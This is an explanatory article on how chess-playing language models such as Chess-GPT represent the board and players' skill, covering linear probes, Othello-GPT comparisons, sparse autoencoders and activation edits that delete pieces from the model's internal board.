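# How chess-playing language models represent the board and the players' skill

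## Chess games as text, and what a linear probe measures

A chess language model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind systems such as ChatGPT, that learns chess only by predicting the next token of written games. A token is the unit of text the model handles, here a single character or the name of a square. Nobody gives the model a board, the rules or the aim of the game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, had both the rules and the true position.

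Small chess language models play legal and fairly competent chess. Researchers found that a very simple classifier can recover from the models' internal activity which piece is on each square and whether the players are strong or weak, even though the game text doesn't explicitly include either.

### Two notations

Scholar's Mate, a trap that beginners learn early, ends a game in four moves. In Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual format for chess files, the moves look like this:

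`1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5 Nf6 4.Qxf7#`

In the notation of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol that connects chess programs, the same game looks like this:

`e2e4 e7e5 f1c4 b8c6 d1h5 g8f6 h5f7`

Each square is named by a letter for its column and a number for its row, counted from White's side. *PGN-Standard*, which defines the first format, represents a move as a piece letter (none for a pawn) and the destination square, with special notation for captures, checks and castling. A UCI move is the starting square followed by the destination. *UCI (=universal chess interface)* treats castling as a king move, so White's short castling is e1g1 in UCI and O-O in PGN.

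The last move of the game, 4.Qxf7#, gives the move number, the piece (Q for queen), the fact of a capture (x), the destination (f7) and checkmate (#). It omits where the queen came from and what it captured. The UCI version, h5f7, gives the queen's starting square but does not show that the piece is a queen, or that the move is a capture or checkmate. A reader has to replay the game to recover what either notation omits. The pawn captured on f7 does not appear earlier in either version of the game, because it had never moved.

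Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) chose UCI notation for *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* because PGN omits a move's starting square. For example, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, a PGN move that starts with B could be by either of White's bishops.

The spelling of a PGN move can depend on pieces that the move does not involve. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1, and both can go to e2. The g1 knight's move is then written Nge2, with the g to tell the knights apart. If a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, and the move is written Ne2. A model that predicts the next character well in such positions has to take the bishop into account. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) points out more generally that UCI text shows the moves but not the state of the game, which the model must reconstruct.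 That state includes the remaining castling rights as well as the positions of the pieces.

A PGN file also has a header above the moves. In the sample game that the chess site Lichess publishes with its database, the header gives the players' names, the result, the opening and the two ratings, 2100 for White and 2000 for Black. A player's Elo rating rises when they score better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they score worse. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), converts a lead of 200 points into an expected score of 0.76 per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, for its own pool of players, so a Lichess rating of 1500 and a FIDE rating of 1500 need not indicate the same strength.

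### Chess-GPT and a UCI model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models, both called Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Each character of PGN is one token, and the games use only 32 characters: the ten digits, the eight column letters, the capitals B, K, N, O, Q and R, the x that marks a capture, and seven marks including the space. The models can take in at most 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns. Training the smaller model took 72 hours on one consumer graphics card.

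The players' ratings do not appear in this text, so the models can only infer playing strength from the moves. In the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen describes training batches that open with ";1.", a delimiter followed immediately by the first move. The 32 characters include no square brackets or quotation marks, so a header field could not occur in its normal form. The size of the dataset also suggests that headers were left out. Its 6.5 billion characters cover 16 million games, or about 400 characters per game, and the header of Lichess's sample game alone is longer than that.

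The 8-layer model makes a legal move 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. If errors were independent, the models would play 40 moves without an illegal one in about 85% and 92% of games. These rates probably depend heavily on the volume of training text. Toshniwal and colleagues prompted a 12-layer model with the starting square of the next move and checked whether its top choice of destination was legal. It was legal 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games and 97.7% after training on 200,000.

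To measure playing strength, Karvonen matched Chess-GPT against Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, at its weakest setting, level 0. Counting draws as half a win, the 8-layer model scored 46% and the 16-layer model 64%. On FIDE's conversion table, these scores correspond to ratings about 30 points below Stockfish's and 100 points above it. Stockfish's estimated rating at this level is around 1300 Elo. Its developers put level 0 at 1320 with two minutes per move, while Karvonen allowed a tenth of a second. The shorter time seems to matter little at this level, since Stockfish with a tenth of a second per move still scored 45% against a copy of itself that had ten seconds.

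Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 Chess-GPT games and found that by the tenth turn (20 individual moves), none matched a game in the training set. This rules out the possibility that the model was simply reciting whole games. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar positions, because human games share openings and common patterns even when no two are identical. For this reason, Walker and Lyons test their own models on random legal games.

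In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on UCI records of the 94 million games that Lichess users played in June 2023. The model's vocabulary has 72 tokens (the 64 squares, four promotion pieces and four special markers), and its internal vectors have 768 numbers. It outputs a legal move 99.9% of the time, and most of its errors come right after pawn promotions, which are rare in the training text.

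### From activations to probabilities

Inside a transformer, every token position has a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in Chess-GPT). Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values for a particular input are called activations. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding computes a score for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying each entry of the vector by a weight and adding up the products. Each token has its own set of weights. Chess-GPT's vocabulary has 32 tokens, so it produces 32 scores at each step.

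The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "1.e4 e5 2." and only two characters are possible, N with a score of 3 and B with a score of 1. The exponentials of the scores are 20.09 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.881 for N and 0.119 for B. N is therefore 7.39 times as likely as B, and the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, the difference between the two scores.

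The logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities is their log-odds. In a softmax it always equals a difference of scores, because the sum in the denominator cancels. If a third candidate, Q, joins with a score of 2, the probabilities of N and B fall to 0.665 and 0.090, but their ratio is still 7.39. And since each score is a weighted sum of the entries of the final vector *x*, the difference is a weighted sum too:

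$$\ln\frac{p_N}{p_B} = z_N - z_B = (u_N - u_B)\cdot x$$

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. One example is *u*<sub>N</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>, where *u*<sub>N</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the unembedding weights for the tokens N (knight) and B (bishop). Projecting an activation onto a direction (multiplying entry by entry and adding up) gives a score for some property. For *u*<sub>N</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>, the score measures how strongly the model favours a knight move over a bishop move.

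### What a probe measures

A linear probe does the same arithmetic for a property that a researcher chooses. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The probe takes the activations *h* at one layer and computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

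The researcher fits the weights *W* and *b* on labelled examples while the network stays frozen, then tests the probe on fresh ones. Labels are easy to get in chess, because ordinary software can replay a game and list the piece on every square, and the PGN header gives the players' ratings. Each row of *W* is a direction that corresponds to one class the probe can choose. As with tokens, the log-odds between two classes, such as "strong player" and "weak player", depend on the difference between their rows.

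The list of moves determines the board, so the model's input already contains the information about the board. Alain and Bengio make a similar point about networks in general. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, though it can change the form of that information. For example, the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain all the information in the picture, but a person needs to see the picture to recognise the lion.

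A linear probe tests whether a network's activations represent the board in a form that a weighted sum can read. A weighted sum over the raw tokens cannot replay a game, because it gives the tokens h5 and f7 the same contribution whatever came before them. The move h5f7 may put a queen or a bishop on f7, depending on what earlier moves left on h5. If a weighted sum over the activations gets the board right, then the network has already done the part of the computation that a weighted sum cannot do. This is Karvonen's argument for linear probes, and it depends on the probe being weak. A powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game itself, so its success would be little evidence of what the network computes.

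Some of a probe's accuracy may not come from what the network learned in training. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained image classifier, its random layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results. This control is quite demanding for chess, because a probe on Karvonen's random networks classifies about 75% of squares correctly. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus in the field that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the property may be present at that point in the network in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

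Even if a probe succeeds and has a good control, the network may not use the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Davis and colleagues add that a probe may pick up incidental correlations. For instance, a probe for playing strength might respond to the number of undefended pieces on the board, which tends to differ between strong and weak players.

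Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports a common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, whereas complex probes may infer features it does not. This view is partly right, because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream and so can read anything a linear probe can. But the layer may not use that information. To establish that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's moves change accordingly.

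The unembedding is linear, so the final activations must contain a direction for whether the next character is likelier to be N or B. This reasoning doesn't extend to the contents of a square or a player's rating. Chess-GPT has a token for the letter N, which it produces when a knight moves, but it has no token for "black knight on c6", "f7 is empty" or "White is rated 2100". Yet in the 16-layer model, Karvonen's linear probes classify 99.6% of squares correctly and separate strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy. This leaves open why the board and the players' strength both lie along directions, since the training objective depends only on the probabilities of the 32 characters, and a model could in principle store both in a form that no weighted sum would recover.

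## Reading the position of every piece

The method for reading a board out of a language model comes from work on Othello, a game with simpler rules than chess. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record is a list of squares, so it shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour.

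### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorized games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02%.

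Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with at least 26.7% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe (a small neural network with one hidden layer) cut the error to 1.7% at layer 7, but its error on the untrained network never fell below 25%. The researchers concluded that if the model represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

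In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe on the same model to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent's), instead of black or white. The probe got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer. With the black and white labels, a linear probe got only 75.0% right and a non-linear one 98.7%. Guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game would get 61.8% right.

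The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but they are not equally easy for a weighted sum. Let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc is black when *t* and *m* have the same sign and white when they differ. Suppose a model stores *t* and *m* along two directions, and a linear probe for colour computes *at* + *bm* + *k*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

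$$a + b + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + k > 0$$

and adding them gives *k* > 0. The two white cases require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + k < 0$$

and adding them gives *k* < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four, so the probe fails even though the activations determine the colour completely. A hidden layer can combine *t* and *m*, which would explain why the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues succeeded.

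The score of 75% also fits this account. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on about 76% of squares.

Whether a representation looks linear therefore depends on which property the researcher labels, and a researcher who tries enough labels may find one that fits by chance. Nanda and colleagues found separate evidence for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. Some of its attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reproduced the probe result almost exactly, with accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard,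 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and reported up to 99% accuracy with an unsupervised method and similar board features across the models.

Karvonen points out that the linear probes worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on games between people. A model might need random games to form a board representation, since they cover the possible positions far more evenly than human play does. Karvonen suspected instead that the human dataset, with 132,921 games, was too small. His chess dataset also consists of human games but is 120 times as large.

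### The chess probe

For square *i* at layer *l*, Karvonen's probe computes

$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l})$$

Here *A* is the vector of 512 activations after the layer, and *W* is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns. Each column corresponds to one possible state of a square (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). The probe predicts the state with the highest score. The 64 probes for a board work separately, so they can predict two white kings on the same board.

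For each layer, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move, for a total of 2,048 probes in the 16-layer model. Within each set, the player to move is always the same color, so labeling pieces "mine" and "yours" is equivalent to labeling them "white" and "black". The choice of labels matters when a single probe has to cover both players' turns. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that linear probes on chess models then succeed with "mine" and "yours" but fail with "white" and "black", as they do on Othello-GPT.

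A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the text it reads the activations. Karvonen and colleagues use the period after each move number, as in "4.", where the model predicts the first character of White's move. In the middle of a move such as Nf3, it is unclear which board position counts as correct. Linear probes recover little of the position at some characters, so the published accuracies are higher than they would be there.

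Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the model had seen in training. The best probes classify 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. On untrained networks of the same sizes, the figures are 74.7% and 75.0%.

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare pieces, so Karvonen also gives an F1 score for each type of piece. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's "knight" predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual knights that the probe identifies). A perfect score is 1.

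| Content of square | 16 layers, own | 16 layers, opposing | 8 layers, own | 8 layers, opposing | Untrained 16 layers, own | Untrained 16 layers, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.631 | 0.602 |
| Knight | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.499 | 0.473 |
| Bishop | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Rook | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.646 | 0.647 |
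| Queen | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| King | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.644 | 0.667 |

Empty squares score 0.997 in the 16-layer model, 0.993 in the 8-layer model and 0.818 in the untrained 16-layer network.

The probes identify the pieces of the player to move better than the opponent's, except for pawns in the 16-layer model. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the average shortfall from a perfect score is two to three times as large for the opponent's pieces. The untrained networks show almost no gap, so it comes from training. The gap is relevant to theories of why the directions exist, because the piece that moves next always belongs to the player to move.

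Accuracy peaks at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and at layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. The larger model takes twice as many layers to reach comparable accuracy, and its final board is slightly more accurate. Karvonen had thought it would be most efficient for a model to compute the board as early as possible and leave the remaining layers for choosing a move.

### Why an untrained network scores 75%

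Much of a chess position can be predicted from the move number alone. Take the game from the previous section after three moves by each side (1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5 Nf6). Six pieces have moved without any captures, so 12 of the 64 squares differ from the starting position. Someone who guessed the starting position without seeing any of the moves would get the other 52 right, or 81%. This guess gets worse later in the game, but "empty" becomes a better guess as more squares become empty.

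A probe can make such guesses even from an untrained transformer, because the activations still depend on how far into the text the current character is and keep traces of recent characters. Davis and colleagues report a similar figure for their UCI model. Their probes classified 78% of squares correctly from its embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer and hold only the current token and its place in the sequence.

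Karvonen and colleagues measured how much the starting position contributes. They trained a sparse autoencoder (a tool for finding directions without labels, described below) on first-layer activations from the 8-layer Chess-GPT, which contain very little board information. Its F1 score for reconstructing boards was 0.52, but fell to 0.01 when they stopped counting pieces that were still on their starting squares. Under the same rule, a linear probe scores 0.26 on an untrained network and 0.98 on the trained one. This shows the advantage of training more clearly than comparing 99.6% with 75% does, because the squares that an untrained network gets right are mostly the easy ones.

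### From squares to whole boards

A probe that is right on 99.6% of squares makes an average of 0.26 errors per board. If the errors were independent, the share of boards without errors would be 0.996 to the 64th power, or about 77%. For the 8-layer model, where the probe is right on 99.1% of squares, the share would be about 56%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the probes put a knight on the wrong square, they usually make two errors, one on the knight's actual square and one on the square where they put it. Strange positions probably also produce more errors than familiar openings. When errors cluster, fewer boards contain any. If errors always came in pairs, about 88% of the 16-layer model's boards and 75% of the 8-layer model's would be perfect. The lowest possible shares, with exactly one error on every faulty board, are 74% and 42%. For the larger model, assuming independence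 therefore gives a figure close to the lowest possible share.

Walker and Lyons measured accuracy on whole positions directly. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output 75 labels after every move: the contents of the 64 squares and 11 others for the side to move, castling rights, en passant captures and move counters. Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks received the correct board during training, so their results provide little evidence about what a network learns from next-token prediction. The results show how accuracy per label relates to accuracy for whole positions. The last column of this table is the share of positions that would be entirely correct if errors were independent.

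| Transformer and test games | Labels correct | Positions entirely correct | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million parameters, human games | 95.83% | 26.7% | 4% |
| 7.8 million, human games | 99.45% | 74.4% | 66% |
| 36.7 million, random games cut to human lengths | 99.96% | 97.4% | 97% |
| 36.7 million, full-length random games | 99.33% | 72.9% | 60% |

The errors cluster in most rows, as expected, but not in all. Between moves 400 and 420 of the random games (counting each player's move separately), the largest transformer gets 96.04% of labels right but only 0.04% of whole positions. If its errors were independent, it would get about 5% of positions entirely right. One possible cause is a label that is wrong nearly every time, such as a move counter higher than the values common in training.

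On human games the same transformer gets 99.96% of positions entirely right, and 99.95% of those that never occurred in the training games. A transformer of this size can therefore track a chess board almost perfectly without memorising positions. Random games are harder even at the same length, although they use the same set of moves as the training data. Karvonen tested the Chess-GPT probes on human games, so their accuracy is probably below 99.6% in positions that people rarely reach.

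### A second chess model

Davis and colleagues probed their 12-layer UCI model with the same 13 classes. They objected to "mine" and "yours" because, they argued, White and Black use very different strategies. They instead trained separate probes for five phases of a move: White's starting square, White's destination, the same two for Black, and promotions. Each phase except promotions belongs to one player, so these probes avoid the problem of changing turns, but they don't show which description suits the model better.

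Accuracy rises from 78% at the embeddings to 90% after layer 3 and 95% after layers 6 to 8, then falls to 93% or 94%. As in Chess-GPT, the board is easiest to read in layers well before the output. The peak is much lower than Karvonen's 99.6%, probably because Davis and colleagues took their activations from the last five tokens of each game, when the pieces are furthest from their starting squares. Some of those tokens also fall in the middle of a move.

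A linear probe that is 95% accurate per square gets about three squares wrong per board on average, yet this model makes legal moves 99.9% of the time. Either the activations contain more information about the board than a linear probe recovers, or the model can usually move legally without an accurate picture of every square.

The probe weights themselves have a simple structure. Davis and colleagues trained one probe for the kind of piece, another for its colour and a third for both together. The weights of the combined probe are approximately the sum of the other two:

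$$w_{\text{white knight}} \approx w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{knight}}$$

Eight vectors, six for the kinds of piece and two for the colours, can therefore approximate the directions for all twelve pieces on a square. So the vector that changes a black knight to a white knight is roughly the same as the one that changes a black queen to a white queen.

Davis and colleagues also tested whether the activations depend on the position or on the moves that led to it. For example, 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.Nc3 Nf6 and 1.Nc3 Nc6 2.Nf3 Nf6 lead to the same board. From 200,000 move sequences, they selected groups of sequences that ended in the same arrangement of pieces. They compared the activations at the final token using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the embeddings, the similarity was only 0.04 higher for vectors from the same position than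 for random pairs. The difference grew to 0.54 at layer 7, 0.58 at layer 8 and 0.70 at layer 12, and was statistically significant at every layer.

When different sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model's activations are similar but not identical, so describing the model as path independent is too strong. The activations should retain some information about earlier moves, because the arrangement of the pieces does not determine castling rights or whether an en passant capture is legal. The order of moves may also carry information about the players.

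The high similarity at the last layer is weaker evidence about the board than similarity at the middle layers, where the probes read the board best. The final vector determines the scores for the next token, and two games that reach the same position usually call for the same moves, so their final vectors should be alike however the model works.

### Finding the board without labels

A probe can only find what a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector *x* from a large stock of directions *d*, using only a few at a time:

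$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

The number *f* measures how strongly each direction (or "feature") is present, and it is zero for most features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features. Researchers can then check whether individual features match facts about the board.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on the 8-layer Chess-GPT, using activations after layer 6. They reconstructed boards using only features that, when active, indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. The best autoencoder reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for an autoencoder trained on an untrained network. The single best feature for each combination of piece and square had an average F1 of only 0.48. Many features respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white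 knight on f3. These features help to reconstruct a board but do not match any one square.

One feature responds to a knight on e2 or e7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back row, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. If so, the model represents the board from the point of view of the player to move, and even turns the board around to match. Probes trained separately for each player could not have revealed this.

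Davis and colleagues read the board less accurately with autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with 12,288 features at each layer of their model, then trained a linear probe on the features. The probe identified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for a probe trained on the activations. At layer 1 it reached 77%, slightly below the 78% obtained from the embeddings alone. They attribute the loss to the lack of labels, since an autoencoder may merge unrelated facts when that makes the activations easier to reconstruct. Ordinary probes are better for reading a board, but the autoencoders provide evidence that board facts stand out in Chess-GPT's activations even to a method that isn't trained to find them.

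Linear probes do less well on facts that depend on how several pieces relate. At layer 6 of the 8-layer model, Karvonen and colleagues report F1 scores of 1.00 for whether the player is in check, 0.96 for the squares the opponent threatens and 0.92 for the squares the player can move to. The scores fall to 0.68 for forks (attacks on two pieces at once), 0.67 for pins and 0.66 for whether the player can capture the queen. These lower scores suggest that the model does not represent these facts linearly, and may not represent them at all. The score is also only 0.72 for whether any possible move would need an extra letter to tell two pieces apart. PGN requires that distinction, but the model may work it out only after choosing a piece.

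### How a transformer can compute a board

A conventional chess program updates the board after every move. A transformer can't do this for a long game. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the model would need one layer for every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello would require 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

Chess notation allows shortcuts for working out the position. In UCI text, a square is nearly always occupied if it was last mentioned as a destination and empty if it was last mentioned as a starting square. The exceptions are the rook's squares in castling and the square of a pawn captured en passant. Identifying the piece on a square is harder, since a reader may have to trace it back through several moves. PGN gives the kind of piece, but the reader has to work out, for example, which knight moved before marking its old square as empty.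 *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) studies a transformer trained on PGN games and proposes an algorithm by which the model computes the board.

Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer of Othello-GPT copy information about which squares players have used to later positions in the text. After this step alone, a linear probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The model takes longer to compute which player owns each disc, because each move can change the colour of several discs.

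According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research programme, the model seems to determine ownership with many local rules that are usually right. When a player has placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers correct the mistake. This fits the gradual rise in probe accuracy from layer to layer, although the report does not rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm.

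Othello-GPT does not always need a complete representation of the board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes get all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the model's output scores pick out exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often finds the legal moves at the earlier layer. As the board fills up, fewer squares are empty and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to find them.

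## Editing the model's board

A board edit tests whether the model uses the board that a probe reads from its activations. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads a different board, leaves the game text unchanged, and checks which board the model's next moves fit. The moves in the text still lead to the old board, so any shift towards the new board must come from the changed activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats such a shift as strong evidence that a model computes a stand-in for the board and uses it to choose moves.

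Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind, on Othello-GPT. Their probes were non-linear, so they had to adjust the activations step by step until the probe gave the desired board, then repeat this after each later layer, as Baldwin explains in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024). Nanda and colleagues used linear probes, which let them edit the board by adding a vector to the activations. The chess experiments use the same method.

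### Removing the piece that is about to move

Removing a random piece from a chess position leaves most legal moves legal, so a model unaffected by the edit would usually still pass the test. Karvonen therefore removes the piece that the model is about to move. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) similarly uses only altered Othello boards whose legal moves differ from those of the original.

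Suppose Chess-GPT's most likely move takes the white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen deletes that pawn from a copy of the board in ordinary chess software. He also takes the linear probe's "my pawn" column for c2, scales it to length 1, and subtracts a multiple of it from the residual stream. The model then continues the unchanged PGN text five times, sampling each character in proportion to its probability. The software checks whether each move is legal on the board without the pawn.

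The arithmetic is easier to follow if the residual stream has three numbers instead of 512. Let the activations be *A* = (2, 1, 1) and the probe column for "my pawn on c2" be *P* = (3, 0, 4). The probe's score for the pawn is

$$A \cdot P = 2\times3 + 1\times0 + 1\times4 = 10$$

The length of *P* is 5, so the vector to subtract is *V* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each unit of *V* lowers the score by *V* · *P*, which is 5. To bring the score down to a target *t*, the scale *s* must be

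$$s = \frac{A\cdot P - t}{V\cdot P}$$

Karvonen tried a target of −10. In this example that gives *s* = 20/5 = 4, and the activations become (−0.4, 1, −2.2), which have a score of −1.2 − 8.8 = −10. If the score for "empty" is 0, the softmax now makes a pawn on c2 about 22,000 times less likely than an empty square.

A fixed scale is simpler. A scale of 1.5 would lower the score in this example by 7.5, whatever its starting value. The target's success rate was consistently 1 to 2% lower, even though the target adapts to each position. Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* describes other refinements that did not help, including gradient descent on the activations. Subtracting the pawn vector worked less often when the vector for an empty square was also added. If the edit is too small, the model makes the same moves as before, and if it is too large, the model produces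 random characters.

### Results in 5,000 positions

Editing several layers at once gave the best results, with four layers edited at a scale of 1.5 in the 8-layer model and five at a scale of 2.0 in the 16-layer model. The table shows the share of sampled moves that were legal.

| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
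| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without an edit, only about 41% of moves are legal on the altered board, mostly because the model moves the deleted piece.

The edit does more than discourage moves with the pawn. That alone would raise the figures for the altered board, but it would not produce moves that are legal only there, such as a queen on d3 moving to c2, where the pawn used to stand. The table shows that the edited models do make such moves. In the 16-layer model, 92.0% of moves are legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% of all moves are legal only on the altered board. In the 8-layer model, the share is at least 8.6%. The edit must be the cause, because unedited models almost never play a move that is illegal on the original board.

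Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, using larger scales. The last column compares each result with the 41.0% of moves that are legal without an edit.

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board | Difference from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
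| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

A single edit at layer 5 works almost as well as edits at four layers, but the success rate depends heavily on the layer. Editing at layer 1 or 2 mostly does damage, lowering the success rate below the unedited model's 41%. Editing at layer 8 has almost no effect on the rate. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains, so an edit there can shift the scores of individual characters, but no later layer can compute how the missing pawn affects the other pieces. The higher rates at the middle layers suggest that the edit works by changing what later layers compute.

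Karvonen also tried a range of scales in each position and kept the best one, which brought the share of legal moves to about 98%. This is an upper bound, as stated in a comment in his code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, because he chose the scale after seeing which moves were legal. The bound may also be loose, since the moves are random samples and some batches of five will contain more legal moves by chance. If every move had an independent 92% chance of being legal at any scale, taking the better of two batches would give 97.6% on average. Moves sampled in the same position are unlikely to be independent, so chance probably explains less of the gain than this calculation suggests. Still, the 98% does not show that a better choice of scale would fix most of the failures.

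### Effects on other pieces

After the edit removes the c2 pawn, the probes no longer detect it, but they also detect the other white pawns less clearly. Overlapping directions would have this effect. In the three-number example, if the probe column for a pawn on b2 is (1, 4, 1), its score falls from 7 to −0.4 + 4 − 2.2 = 1.4, even though the edit was meant to change only c2. The score would stay the same only if the b2 and c2 directions were perpendicular.

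In an Othello example from Baldwin, changing the disc on A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged. But the edit also changed B2 in the model's internal board, and the model then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. This output was wrong for the intended board but correct for the board that the probes decoded after the edit. Probe directions are more similar for adjacent squares than for distant ones. Baldwin could not tell whether the model itself stores neighbouring squares along overlapping directions or whether the probe relies on correlations between their contents.

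### Half a million edits

Davis and colleagues tested the method on a much larger scale, with 498,058 edits to their 12-layer UCI model. Like Karvonen, they subtracted the probe vector of the piece that the model was about to move. They scored the results by legal move probability mass, the total probability that the model gives to tokens that can form part of a legal move:

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

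Here *y* is the model's probability for each token, and *G*<sub>*B*</sub> is the set of legal tokens on board *B*. Suppose the model is choosing a starting square and gives d2 a probability of 0.5, g1 0.3 and e4 0.2. If only the piece on e4 has no legal move, the mass is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. This measure doesn't depend on which token is sampled, but it covers only the next token, whereas Karvonen's test requires a complete legal move.

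The unedited model puts 0.997 of its probability on tokens that are legal on the original board. For the board without the piece, this falls to 0.41, because the model's most likely move, which gets about 60% on average, is now illegal. Subtracting the probe vector raises the figure to 0.888, recovering about 81% of the loss. By the same calculation, Karvonen's edits recover 87% in the 16-layer model and 84% in the 8-layer model.

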